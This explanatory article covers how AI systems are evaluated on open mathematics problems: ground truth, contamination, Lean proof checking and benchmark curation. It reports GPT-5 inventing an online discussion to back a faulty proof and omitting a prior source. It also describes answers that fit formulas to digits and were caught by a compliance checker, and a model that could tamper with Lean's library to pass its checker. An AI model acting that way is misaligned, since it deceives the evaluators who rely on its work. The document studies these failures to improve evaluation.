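# Ground truth for evaluating AI systems on open research problems

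## Open problems, labels and what can serve as ground truth

An open research problem is a question whose answer is unknown to the relevant experts at a stated date. Evaluators have begun to test AI systems on such problems, mostly from mathematics, where benchmarks built on unsolved questions multiplied in 2025 and 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that different models attempt under the same rules. Evaluators usually grade a model's answers against an answer key, but open problems don't have one. They therefore need another way to judge whether an answer is correct, and the reliability of the test results depends on that method.

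Suppose a model submits a ten-page proof of a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to settle for decades. The argument reads well, and the theorems it cites exist. The conjecture may be true, but a wrong sign on page six could still invalidate the rest of the proof.

OpenAI encountered the second possibility in October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of mathematical results. The company withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction on which the other two relied. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

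### The basic terms

The evaluator of the ten-page proof needs an *external label*, which is a verdict on the answer that does not depend on the system under test. A referee's decision and the output of a proof-checking program are both external labels. An external label that declares the answer correct is a *positive label*. The *ground truth* of an evaluation is the set of external labels that the evaluator treats as correct. Ground truth in this sense is a decision about whom or what to believe, so it can be mistaken.

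Evaluators who cannot get labels often use a *proxy metric*, a quantity they measure in place of correctness when correctness is hard or impossible to observe. One example is the number of manuscripts a company publishes. OpenAI's count fell from 722 on a Tuesday to 719 the next day, although the mathematics had not changed.

Three more terms apply when there are many answers to judge. Suppose models submit 200 proofs, of which 10 are correct. The *base rate*, the share of all submitted answers that are correct, is 5%. A referee accepts 12 proofs, of which 8 are correct. The referee's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 8/12, or 67%. The *recall*, the share of correct answers that the referee accepts, is 8/10, or 80%. A referee who accepted every proof would have 100% recall but only 5% precision.

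This arithmetic assumes that somebody already knows which 10 proofs are correct. In practice, an evaluator can only measure a referee against labels that are more trustworthy than the referee, for instance by mixing in proofs whose status is already settled. The base rate is also hard to establish, because developers announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so the public doesn't know how many problems were attempted. The mathematician Terence Tao raised this problem in a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss in *FrontierMath Erdős*. OpenAI's October release partly addressed it. The company said that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Because of this selection, even a perfect audit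 of those 722 manuscripts would provide little evidence of how often the model is right when it attempts a problem.

A correct proof may also not be the model's own work. *Contamination* means that the model has already seen a test item or its solution. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, distinguishes contamination through training data from contamination through what the model retrieves from the internet during the test. He adds that information about a single paper can be scattered across lecture slides, Reddit posts and talk transcripts, so knowing when a model's training data ends is not enough to rule out contamination.

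The usual defence is a *held-out test set*, a set of items withheld from developers and models so that scores reflect ability rather than prior exposure. One example is in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, while Epoch AI held out the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Leaked answers would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI could see, though with so few problems the difference was not statistically significant.

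### Finding an answer and checking it

The *generator–verifier gap* is the difference in difficulty between finding a solution and checking one. For example, someone factoring 8,051 by trying the primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The gap grows with larger numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but if the primes are well chosen, no known method lets conventional computers recover them from the product in any practical time.

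Some open problems have ground truth. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of unsolved problems announced in January 2026, includes the problem of finding a degree-23 polynomial whose symmetry group is M23. Mathematicians believe that such a polynomial exists but have failed to find one. A short program could quickly test any candidate a model produced.

The vast majority of open problems, however, call for a proof of a general statement, as Adamczewski (2026) points out in *OEIS Open*, and a short program cannot check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. A reader has to follow each inference and notice what is missing. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected reviews of AI-written solutions to 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Typical faults included a conditional result presented as unconditional and a finite calculation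 treated as proof for an infinite family, both of which can look correct on the page.

Whether a gap exists depends on the form of the answer as well as on the question. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A counterexample would be a single number, and a program could confirm it unless the number were extremely large. But mathematicians generally think the conjecture is true, and if they are right, only a proof could resolve it. A proof is also easy to check if its author writes it in a formal language that a machine can verify, but this takes a good deal of extra writing.

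### Where an external label can come from

Once in place, a computer check takes almost no effort per answer, less than any other source of ground truth, and it applies the same standard to every AI system. For a concrete object, someone writes a *verifier*, a conventional program that accepts or rejects proposed solutions. For a proof, the model can write in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, whose core program checks every step.

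Automatic checking takes work to set up before any answer can be graded. Epoch AI needs a separate verifier for each of its open problems, and Adamczewski reports that in July 2026 it removed two problems because their verifiers were not reliable enough at detecting correct solutions. For a formal proof, somebody must first translate the question into Lean, and an error in the translation (a *misformalization*) can lead to a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. Epoch AI would ideally have drawn a random sample of all unsolved mathematics problems, but it acknowledges that requiring checkable answers tilts its selection towards concrete questions and away from building new theory.

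Experts can evaluate mathematics that programs cannot check. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set research-level problems for AI systems, relies entirely on expert judgment. In its second round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who had produced them. Two or three referees reviewed each submission, and they could ask for revisions to proofs that a pass-or-fail check would have rejected. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that this yields more nuanced verdicts, but they object that the judgments are subjective and that the organisers must repeat the whole effort for every new system.

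Checking AI-written mathematics is also harder than refereeing human papers. Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the First Proof team, says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that models make mistakes no human who understood the vocabulary would make. If so, a referee's experience of where errors usually occur is of limited help.

An evaluator can also use an answer that somebody knows and the model does not. First Proof does this too, since its contributors pose problems they have solved but never published. These problems are not strictly open, because at least one expert knows the solution, but each one certainly has an answer. Integer answers are easy to grade, because a computer can compare the model's integer with the withheld one. Proofs are harder, because comparing a proof with a different, withheld proof of the same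 theorem doesn't show whether it is correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on these problems is hard to establish without expert review.

The same combination works outside mathematics. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) took questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and asked the original authors to grade the papers that AI agents wrote. Such problems are hard to supply because experts have to do the research and then keep the results private. The problems also may not stay hard enough for long, since AI systems earned at least one passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems in First Proof's second round.

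Some answers cannot be graded when the model gives them, because an experiment has to run, a forecast has to come due, or specialists have to work through a long argument, which typically takes months or years for a major mathematical result. The main advantage of waiting is that a label cannot leak before it exists. The disadvantage is that developers replace their models quickly, so few people may well still be using the system by the time its answer is graded.

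All four sources assume that someone or something can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a collection of real-world problems for testing AI systems, explicitly admits only problems whose correct solution would be "objectively recognizable when it appears", even if it is unknown in advance. It also rules out expert review as the sole basis for deciding success, whereas First Proof relies on expert review alone. They probably disagree partly because their subjects differ. A referee of a mathematical proof can read the whole argument, but a reviewer of a biomedical claim has to take much of it on trust unless the data and the experimental assumptions are open to inspection.

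### Signals from inside the model

A model can also provide information about its own answers by stating a confidence, reviewing its own proof, or attempting the problem twenty times so that an evaluator can count how often the attempts agree. Agreement among a system's own answers or judgments is called *self-consistency*. Evaluators can measure it with little effort for every problem, including those without an external label.

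However, none of it is an external label. A model that recalls a lemma incorrectly is likely to repeat the error in most of the twenty attempts and again during the review. Li and colleagues found solutions that failed this way, where the solver's checks contained the same mathematical error as the argument they were meant to test.

Grades from a second language model come from outside the system being evaluated, but they can't serve as ground truth on their own. In the same study, four models separately graded 82 submissions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and judged 15, 13, 9 and 9 to be full solutions. Without a proof check or a referee to determine which grader is right, an evaluator who treats any one of these counts as ground truth is guessing.

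### Why evaluators gave up the answer key

Tests with known answers were becoming less useful for comparing the best AI models. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that in 2021 an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of grade-school problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023 the same exam was easy for the company's best model. *MathArena* (2025), an evaluation that uses newly held competitions, described the standard school-level and competition collections as largely saturated, meaning that the best models answer nearly every problem correctly, so the scores no longer distinguish them. It also confirmed contamination in the 2024 problems of AIME, an American high-school competition.

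AI systems did well on FrontierMath sooner than expected. In July 2025, AI World reported that Tao had expected even the second-hardest tier to "resist AIs for several years". It put the best score on the hardest tier, the new Tier 4, at 6.3%, with most leading models at zero. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, and in September 2026 OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 98% for that model. Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in the meantime, so the first and last scores are from slightly different tests. On the 41 private problems that remained, 98% would mean 40 correct answers (97.6%).

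Once the best model misses only one question on a test, the test can no longer measure improvement. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in a May 2026 newsletter, listed on the organization's *AI in math*, that new benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the models. A benchmark of open problems lacks the last by definition, since no expert has solved them, and it usually lacks easy grading too.

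The main advantage of open problems, according to Adamczewski, is that they show directly whether AI can advance a field, whereas a hard puzzle with a known answer shows this only by analogy. Their solutions also cannot leak into training data before somebody finds them, and the problems are hard enough to leave room for improvement. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required the solutions as Lean proofs. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on Tier 4, scored 3%, and the other four scored zero. Part of that drop may reflect the difficulty of writing in Lean, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to formalize it.

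Unsolved problems have no answer key, so they can't be graded the way Tier 4 is. On Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and it earns one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Abram describes an uncomfortable choice between known problems, where a good score may only show that the model can look things up, and unknown ones, where the evaluator may be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

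Without an answer key, evaluators also cannot be sure that each problem can be solved. Epoch AI aimed to include only open problems whose contributors thought there was at least an 80% chance that a solution in the required form exists. It later estimated that 10% to 40% of the problems in its set have no such solution. When every model fails on an open problem, evaluators cannot tell whether the models were too weak or the task was impossible.

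## Choosing problems and establishing that they are open

Before a model attempts an open problem, someone has to label it as open, and that label can be wrong. The label is hard to check because no single document can show that a problem is unsolved, although one published proof is enough to show that it is solved. Whoever compiles a list of open problems can only search for solutions and report finding none.

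Mistakes at this stage affect the evaluation's results. If a solution has already been published but overlooked, a model that reproduces it will seem to have made a discovery. A misprint in the question may cause a model to fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

### What "open" means on a list of problems

Several benchmarks draw on Erdős Problems, a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects questions that Paul Erdős posed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) reports that the site listed 1,105 problems on 31 October 2025, 685 of them as open.

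Bloom, in *Erdős Problem #164*, warns readers that the open status reflects his current belief, and that literature he doesn't know about may partly or completely solve the problem. Other people now help keep the statuses up to date. Bloom explained in a February 2026 post on Lean Zulip, a forum for users of the proof assistant Lean, that the site takes each status from a community wiki, although he still sets the green or red marking by hand.

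Bubeck and colleagues write that, in practice, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. This is a much weaker claim than saying that experts have tried to solve the problem and failed.

Larger collections inherit these labels. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) contains 12,151 problem records from 62 sources, 93% of them in mathematics. The October 2026 version labels 6,162 records (50.7%) as open and 5,591 (46.0%) as "unassessed", which means that the source makes no claim about the problem's current status. Most of the rest are partially solved. The largest group, 3,465 records, comes from problem lists that the American Institute of Mathematics keeps from past workshops. An entry may be a question that a participant wrote down years ago and that nobody has updated since.

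The label "open" in this corpus only records what the source claimed on a stated date. Yao and colleagues say they did not check these claims. They also kept duplicates, so 6,162 is not a count of distinct problems. Anyone who wants to test a model on one of these records still has to search the literature first to check whether the problem is open.

The date on the label matters because problems are being solved quickly. When Yao and colleagues re-reviewed an early version of the 200-problem benchmark that accompanies the corpus, they reclassified four open problems that had been resolved during 2026. One was whether ζ(5), the sum of the reciprocals of all fifth powers, is irrational. Adamczewski and Bloom report that OpenAI's October 2026 release solved many of their 68 Erdős problems at once. According to *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026), 645 of the 1,221 problems on Bloom's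 site were open or otherwise unresolved on 17 October 2026. That number had fallen slightly in a year, even though the list had grown by 116 problems. Part of the change may come from people finding old solutions, so it can't be read as a count of new proofs.

### Problems that somebody has already solved

Two contributors to the GPT-5 paper, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, tested the open labels on Bloom's site. For every problem listed as open, they gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to search for a solution despite the label. Bubeck and colleagues report that the search found published solutions to 10 problems and noteworthy partial progress on 10 others. The 10 solved problems are about 1.5% of the nearly 700 listed as open. The true share of wrong labels could be higher, since GPT-5 may have missed some solutions.

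Two cases show why people had overlooked these solutions. Problem 1043 concerns the length of the shadow that a region of the plane, defined by a polynomial, casts on a line. Christian Pommerenke settled it in 1961 in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper he wrote in German. The review of the 1961 paper in MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical reviews, does not mention the solution. The solution to Problem 515 was a special case of a theorem in a 1984 paper. That paper mentions neither Erdős nor his question and uses different vocabulary, so a keyword search would probably have missed it.

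Labeling a solved problem as open also wastes mathematicians' time. As a graduate student, Sawhney worked on Erdős Problem 490 and recommended it to other students before he found that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", gives little indication of which of Erdős's more than one thousand problems it solves.

Google DeepMind later ran its own sweep of the site's open problems and also found existing solutions. Bloom, Terence Tao and others have started posting language models' unsuccessful literature searches on the problem pages. Bubeck and colleagues call such a search a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. This seems better than a keyword search, because a model can recognise a result stated in unfamiliar terms. But a different prompt or a better model may still find a solution that the search missed.

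Curated benchmarks have the same problem. Yao and colleagues included a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of unsolved problems in group theory, among those still open in 2026. They removed it when a second review found the answer already in the literature.

### Filtering three million questions

An evaluator can also start from questions that people have asked online. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selected 500 questions from about 3 million unanswered ones on 80 sites in Stack Exchange, a network where users post questions and vote on them.

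The first stage applied fixed rules. A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers, and rank in the top 10% of its site's unanswered questions by votes. It also had to meet minimums for views and net upvotes; the minimums were 200 to 2,000 views and 5 to 75 net upvotes, depending on the site. The rules excluded questions with images, questions tagged as homework or advice, and questions with "why" in the title, which are often open-ended. This left 33,916 questions, about 1.1% of the original pool.

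Language models did the second round of filtering. GPT-4o attempted each question, and then o4-mini, a reasoning model also made by OpenAI, read the question and the attempt. It estimated the probability that the attempt was correct and the probability that a domain expert would solve the question. It also judged whether the question was well defined, solvable in principle and objective. Nie and colleagues repeated each judgment three times. They kept a question if it passed all the yes-or-no checks every time and the probability estimates averaged at most 40% for the attempt and at most 70% for experts. That left 7,685 questions.

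This filter selects questions on which o4-mini marks GPT-4o's answer as wrong, and these are not exactly the hard questions. If GPT-4o gives a polished but false answer to a question nobody has solved, and o4-mini marks it as correct, the question is dropped. The filter may therefore remove questions on which models make persuasive mistakes, which an evaluator would particularly want to keep. It also keeps an easy question if GPT-4o happens to get it wrong and o4-mini underestimates the chance that an expert could answer it.

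The average estimated correctness of GPT-4o's attempts fell from 51.2% before this stage to 14.1% after it. Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that the remaining questions are harder. But o4-mini's estimates determined both which questions passed the cut-off and the average itself, so the average would have fallen even if those estimates had been random.

The filter also changed the mix of subjects. It kept 29% of the science questions but only 152 of the 8,994 technology questions, or less than 2%. GPT-4o may have been good at technology questions, or o4-mini may have overrated its answers. The published counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

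In the final stage, reviewers with PhD-level training looked at the remaining questions alongside three more model-written answers. But on the busiest sites, Nie and colleagues took the questions with the most votes, including the top 200 from MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians. According to their own breakdown, they selected more than 400 of the 500 questions by vote count rather than reviewer judgment.

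Votes show that people want to know the answer to a question, but they are weaker evidence that anyone has tried to solve it. The rule excluding questions that already have answers may remove some of those with the best evidence of effort, because a user who posts a serious partial solution as an answer disqualifies the question.

Some of the 500 questions are unanswered but are not open research problems. One type is a request to identify a science-fiction book from a half-remembered plot, which the book's author would presumably recognise at once.

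### Selection by mathematicians

FrontierMath: Open Problems is much smaller and relies on subject experts to select its problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), one purpose of the set is to provide a "denominator" for AI achievements in mathematics. A list fixed in advance shows which notable problems AI systems fail to solve as well as which ones they solve.

Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviews them for notability. Epoch AI sorts the accepted problems into four tiers:

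- *Moderately Interesting*: someone posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It bears on broader questions, but no large research programme treats it as a priority.
- *Solid Result*: a strong researcher in the area would be pleased if their typical work reached this standard, although few people outside the subfield would pay attention to a solution.
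- *Major Advance*: a typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory or graph theory, would notice the solution and probably learn roughly how it works.
- *Breakthrough*: a typical mathematician in any field would want to hear about the solution, which might rank among the year's best in the whole subject.

The lowest tier is the minimum for inclusion and the only one with conditions that someone could look up. The other three are predictions about how mathematicians would react. When more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lower one, because it would rather upgrade a result later than downgrade it.

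The board members differ on how much an open label shows. In comments that Epoch AI published with the benchmark, Romik calls it a "strong, honest signal" of difficulty. Bloom is more cautious, noting that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty until somebody found a short proof. Litt adds that some solutions may already be implicit in existing literature. The history of Bloom's own website supports the more cautious view.

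Epoch AI removes a problem from the benchmark once an AI system or a person solves it, since a later solution would no longer be a discovery. One problem was removed before the benchmark launched, because a person solved it after the editors had accepted it.

Epoch AI does not give individual systems a percentage score because it retires problems once they are solved. Suppose the set has 50 problems and one model solves 5, or 10%. A later model is tested on the remaining 45 and solves 4, or 8.9%. The later model scores lower, but its set was harder, and it might well have solved the first 5 too. Epoch AI instead keeps a count of solved problems and adds to it only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution.

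A percentage would also be hard to interpret because nobody knows the maximum score. Yao and colleagues imported the full set into their corpus as 49 records. If 10% to 40% of those have no solution in the required form, as Epoch AI guesses, then about 5 to 20 are impossible and a perfect system would score between 60% and 90%. As Litt says, we would never know that it had finished.

### Misstated problems and problems with no solution

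The guess of 10% to 40% combines very rough estimates for each problem. The underlying cause is that a program can often confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. Even if such an object exists, it may be too large for a computer to check.

Epoch AI left out problems where mathematicians broadly agree that the required object doesn't exist, such as a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, but kept problems where there is no consensus. One of these amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. Roughly, the conjecture is that any smooth four-dimensional space with the same topology as a sphere is also equivalent to the ordinary sphere in the stricter sense that calculus requires. If the conjecture is true, no counterexample exists and every model will fail on this problem.

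This problem may be unsolvable, but confirming that would require a proof of the conjecture, which would be a major result. Epoch AI's verifier could not check such a proof, so Epoch AI would wait for the mathematical community to accept it, then credit AI if the proof was mainly AI-generated and remove the problem if it was not.

The benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom largely avoids this difficulty, because it accepts a disproof as well as a proof.

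A list can also misstate a problem that is open. During the GPT-5 search, Bubeck and colleagues found and corrected a misprint in Erdős Problem 1041. Yao and colleagues list a September 2026 solution to that problem, for which an AI system is credited with the key mathematics. A grader still using the misprinted version would have checked this solution against the wrong problem.

Some misstatements are more subtle. Vaught's conjecture, in mathematical logic, says that the number of different countable structures that can satisfy a given theory is either countable or as large as the number of real numbers. Yao and colleagues considered and rejected a formal version that expressed this claim purely in terms of sizes of infinity. That version follows immediately from the continuum hypothesis, which says that no size of infinity lies between the countable one and the number of real numbers. The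 usual axioms of mathematics cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, so no AI model could have disproved the conjecture in this form.

The review caught the fault before any model was tested, but AI agents reviewed the formal statements. An agent that misreads a problem the same way as the model under test would not notice the error.

### Problems that nobody has tried

A problem may also be open because it has received little attention. Such a problem is correctly labeled open, and a solution would still be new, but the solution may be weaker evidence of the model's ability. Solving a problem that ten specialists have given up on is strong evidence, but if no specialist has looked at the problem, solving it may only show that the model was the first to work on it for a few hours.

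It is difficult to tell whether a problem has been neglected, because mathematicians seldom publish failed attempts. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions may be unsolved because they have received little attention, and they use votes and views to reduce this risk. The same doubt applies to the conjectures in Adamczewski's *OEIS Open*, which come from an encyclopedia of integer sequences.

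Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan's case is unusually well documented because they described it themselves, in an account for Bubeck and colleagues. They had wondered for years how few parity checks an error-correcting code needs to exclude a family of patterns built from *n* points. A simple random argument shows that about *n* checks are enough. They gave the question to GPT-5 "without really thinking about it" themselves.

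GPT-5 first offered several faulty arguments that *n* checks were also necessary, and at one point invented an online discussion to support this. When challenged, it produced a correct proof that at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. The two researchers then found a construction that uses exactly that many, which fully answered a question that had interested them for years.

They soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. The problem had looked open because they had not worked on it seriously or found Alon's paper. GPT-5 had not mentioned the paper, but GPT-5 Pro identified it when asked about the question in a new conversation. A model's failure to cite a source is therefore poor evidence that its proof is original.

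The requirement for ten years and two independent teams helps FrontierMath: Open Problems avoid problems that are unsolved only because few people have tried them. Some problems ask for an improvement on an existing record, and Epoch AI marks these as solved once an AI system beats the record. It plans to keep testing models against the new record, but not as an official problem, because few people will have tried to beat it.

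## Solutions a computer can check

Before a computer can check a concrete object or a formal proof, someone has to write down exactly what counts as a solution. Many of the errors that benchmark developers have reported come from this step.

### Objects, records and formulas

One problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians had never found one of that size. Checking a candidate means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes a computer a few seconds at most. Other problems in the set need more complicated verifiers that rely on specialised mathematical software, according to Epoch AI. Each model gets four attempts at every problem and can run code and search the web.

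A verifier can confirm that an answer is correct, but not whether a person or an AI found it. In August 2026, Epoch AI marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI after a researcher at Anthropic, which develops Claude, credited a solution to three people and Claude. Huang and colleagues solved the M23 problem the same month, also with help from AI. One of them said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human reasoning and the AI's, so Epoch AI counted the problem as solved by humans. It has since added a "human + AI" label for such cases.

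*HorizonMath* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) is a similar benchmark published with its verifiers, so anyone can run it. Its size depends on the version. Adamczewski and the dataset description in the latest draft both give 101 problems, but the results in that draft cover 113. Ten of the 113 have known solutions and serve for calibration, which leaves 103 in the unsolved tiers.

Some HorizonMath problems ask for an object that may not exist. One asks for three Latin squares of order 10 that are all orthogonal to one another, and nobody knows whether three such squares exist. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of ten symbols occurs once in every row and every column. Two of these squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces all 100 possible pairs of symbols. If a model submitted three grids, a program could check that each is a Latin square and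 that every two are orthogonal.

Other problems require a model to beat a published record. In one, the model must find seven rows of six whole numbers, with each row starting at 0 and increasing. The differences between numbers in the same row must all be distinct across the whole array, and the largest number should be as small as possible. The published record is 112, so a model passes with 111 or less. The largest number can't be below 105, because each of the seven rows has 15 differences and all 105 must be different positive whole numbers. A program can check an answer exactly by listing the differences to look for repeats and finding the largest number.

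Most of the problems require a *closed form*, a finite expression built from standard functions that exactly equals some number. These are harder to check, because a program can compute the number to many digits, but matching digits don't prove that a formula is exact.

### One problem from prompt to verdict

A 2024 paper by Daisuke Takahashi on spinors, which physicists use to describe particles such as electrons, contains an integral for which the paper gives no closed form. Wang and colleagues turned it into a benchmark problem. The prompt defined the number as

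I₀ = (4√2/π) ∫₀¹ (1 + √z)/(1 + z)³ · [2E(z) − (1 − z)K(z)] dz

where K and E are the complete elliptic integrals, standard functions that also appear in problems such as finding the perimeter of an ellipse. The model had to return a short Python function containing a closed form. The prompt ruled out numerical integration, infinite series, hard-coded decimals, and the same integral in disguise.

GPT-5.4 Pro answered with

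I₀ = Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole.

The answer then went through two checks. A language model, which Wang and colleagues call the compliance checker, examined the code for forbidden operations. A conventional program then evaluated the formula and compared the result with a reference value for the integral. For this type of problem, the two must agree to 20 digits, or to all the digits of the reference value if it has fewer. Both values begin 1.774250423444665045, and they agreed to 140 digits, so the answer passed.

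This was strong evidence, but not a proof. If a solver tried a trillion unrelated formulas, the chance that any of them matched 20 digits by luck would be roughly one in 100 million. But different numbers can also agree to many digits for reasons other than luck. The integral of cos(2x) · cos(x) · cos(x/2) · cos(x/3) · … from zero to infinity is not equal to π/8, but the two agree to more than 40 decimal places, so π/8 would pass a 20-digit comparison.

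Wang and colleagues also give a derivation for the spinor integral, which settles the matter in a way the digits could not:

1. An identity called Landen's transformation, followed by two changes of variable, turns the integral into (8√2/π) ∫₀¹ (1 − x²)/(1 + x²)³ · E(1 − x²) dx.
2. Integration by parts replaces E with K. The result equals 2√2/π times F″(1), the second derivative at k = 1 of the function F(k) = ∫₀¹ k·K(1 − x²)/(k² + x²) dx.
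3. Known transformations of elliptic integrals give F(k) = π/(2√(1 + k²)) · K(1/(1 + k²)), which no longer contains an integral over x.
4. Differentiating this twice and setting k = 1 gives I₀ = 2E(1/2) − ½K(1/2). The known values of E and K at 1/2 then give the formula with gamma functions.

A mathematician can confirm each step by hand. The verifier didn't have or need this argument. That is why the method takes little effort, and also why Wang and colleagues regard a formula that passes as a conjecture until someone proves it. They say that experts in the relevant fields verified this solution and five others to problems in the unsolved tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, found all six in its strongest setting. It solved 13 of the 113 problems in total, and the other seven were calibration problems.

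### Where verifiers go wrong

For closed forms, the score depends heavily on the compliance checker. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 problems when Wang and colleagues ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The compliance checker rejected another 50 of its answers that matched the target numerically. Without that check, the model would have scored about 60 out of 113, or 53%, instead of 9%. The prompts show at most five significant figures of the target to discourage models from fitting a formula to the digits, but a model that can run code can often compute more digits itself. The compliance checker is a language model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss subtle loopholes and reject valid but unusual constructions.

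Epoch AI also accepts numerical evidence for some problems, such as factoring very large whole numbers within a time limit. Experts believe this is impossible without a mathematical breakthrough, so a program that did it would almost certainly contain a new idea. Success on a few numbers still wouldn't prove that the method works in general. Epoch AI tries to tune the verifiers for these problems so that any answer they accept is interesting in some way, and it expects to keep adjusting them.

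In July 2026, Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers were unreliable. One asked for a surface with many singularities, which are points where the surface is not smooth. Epoch AI had already changed this problem's prompt in June, because the verifier could not yet handle one of the methods the prompt described. The other problem asked for an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number 1, meaning that passing the string through itself once is enough to undo the knot. Such an algorithm is hard to verify because a program can test it on only a limited number of knots, while a correct algorithm has to work on all of them.

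Mistaken rejections are more dangerous for this benchmark than mistaken acceptances. A mathematician reviews every answer a verifier accepts and will probably catch a false success. A correct answer that the verifier rejects looks like any other failure, and there are too many failures for anyone to read them all. The benchmark could therefore have high precision and poor recall without anyone noticing.

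Epoch AI tests its verifiers on variants of the open problems that already have known solutions, and people and AI models review the code. For the Hadamard problem, a variant could use a smaller matrix that mathematicians have already found. The verifier should accept that matrix and reject a copy with one entry changed. These tests catch ordinary programming mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that the verifier will work on the open problem itself, whose solution may be much larger than the known ones or take an unexpected form, as can happen with the surface problem.

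A correct verifier may still be useless. Epoch AI removed a problem about stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, which are numbers from algebra, because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check. It also removed a Ramsey-style problem about hypergraphs, on the same day as the two faulty verifiers, because it had concluded in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough, so even a correct verifier would have confirmed a result of little interest.

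### How Lean checks a proof

Proofs of general statements need a different method of checking. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. After four years of review, the twelve referees at *Annals of Mathematics* said they were 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then had a computer check the proof, a project that lasted from January 2003 until August 2014.

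Lean, the proof assistant that most of the new benchmarks use, works on the same principle. The evaluator first writes the conjecture in Lean's language. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, looks like this:

```
theorem goldbach : ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n →
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  sorry
```

In words, every even natural number n above 2 is the sum of two primes p and q. The word "sorry" marks where the proof is missing, and the model's task is to replace it with a proof. Words such as "Prime" have precise definitions in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean.

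Lean translates the proof into a much more basic logical language. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the translation step by step. The translator is large and probably contains bugs, but they cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof as long as the kernel is sound.

Every proof rests on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. The benchmarks permit only three standard ones. Roughly, these let mathematicians treat equivalent statements as the same, merge objects that a definition groups together, and pick an element from any nonempty collection. Without this limit, a model could declare the conjecture an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Lean also treats "sorry" as an extra axiom, so an unfinished proof fails the same test.

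OEIS Open, like FrontierMath Erdős, accepts a proof of either an open conjecture or its negation, because evaluators do not know which is true. A task is therefore impossible only if neither the conjecture nor its negation follows from Lean's axioms.

### Keeping the model away from the checker

A model that can run commands on its own copy of Lean might cheat by altering the library so that Lean accepts anything, or by changing the definition of a prime so that the conjecture becomes trivial. Adamczewski guards against this in OEIS Open by splitting each attempt between three isolated environments without internet access.

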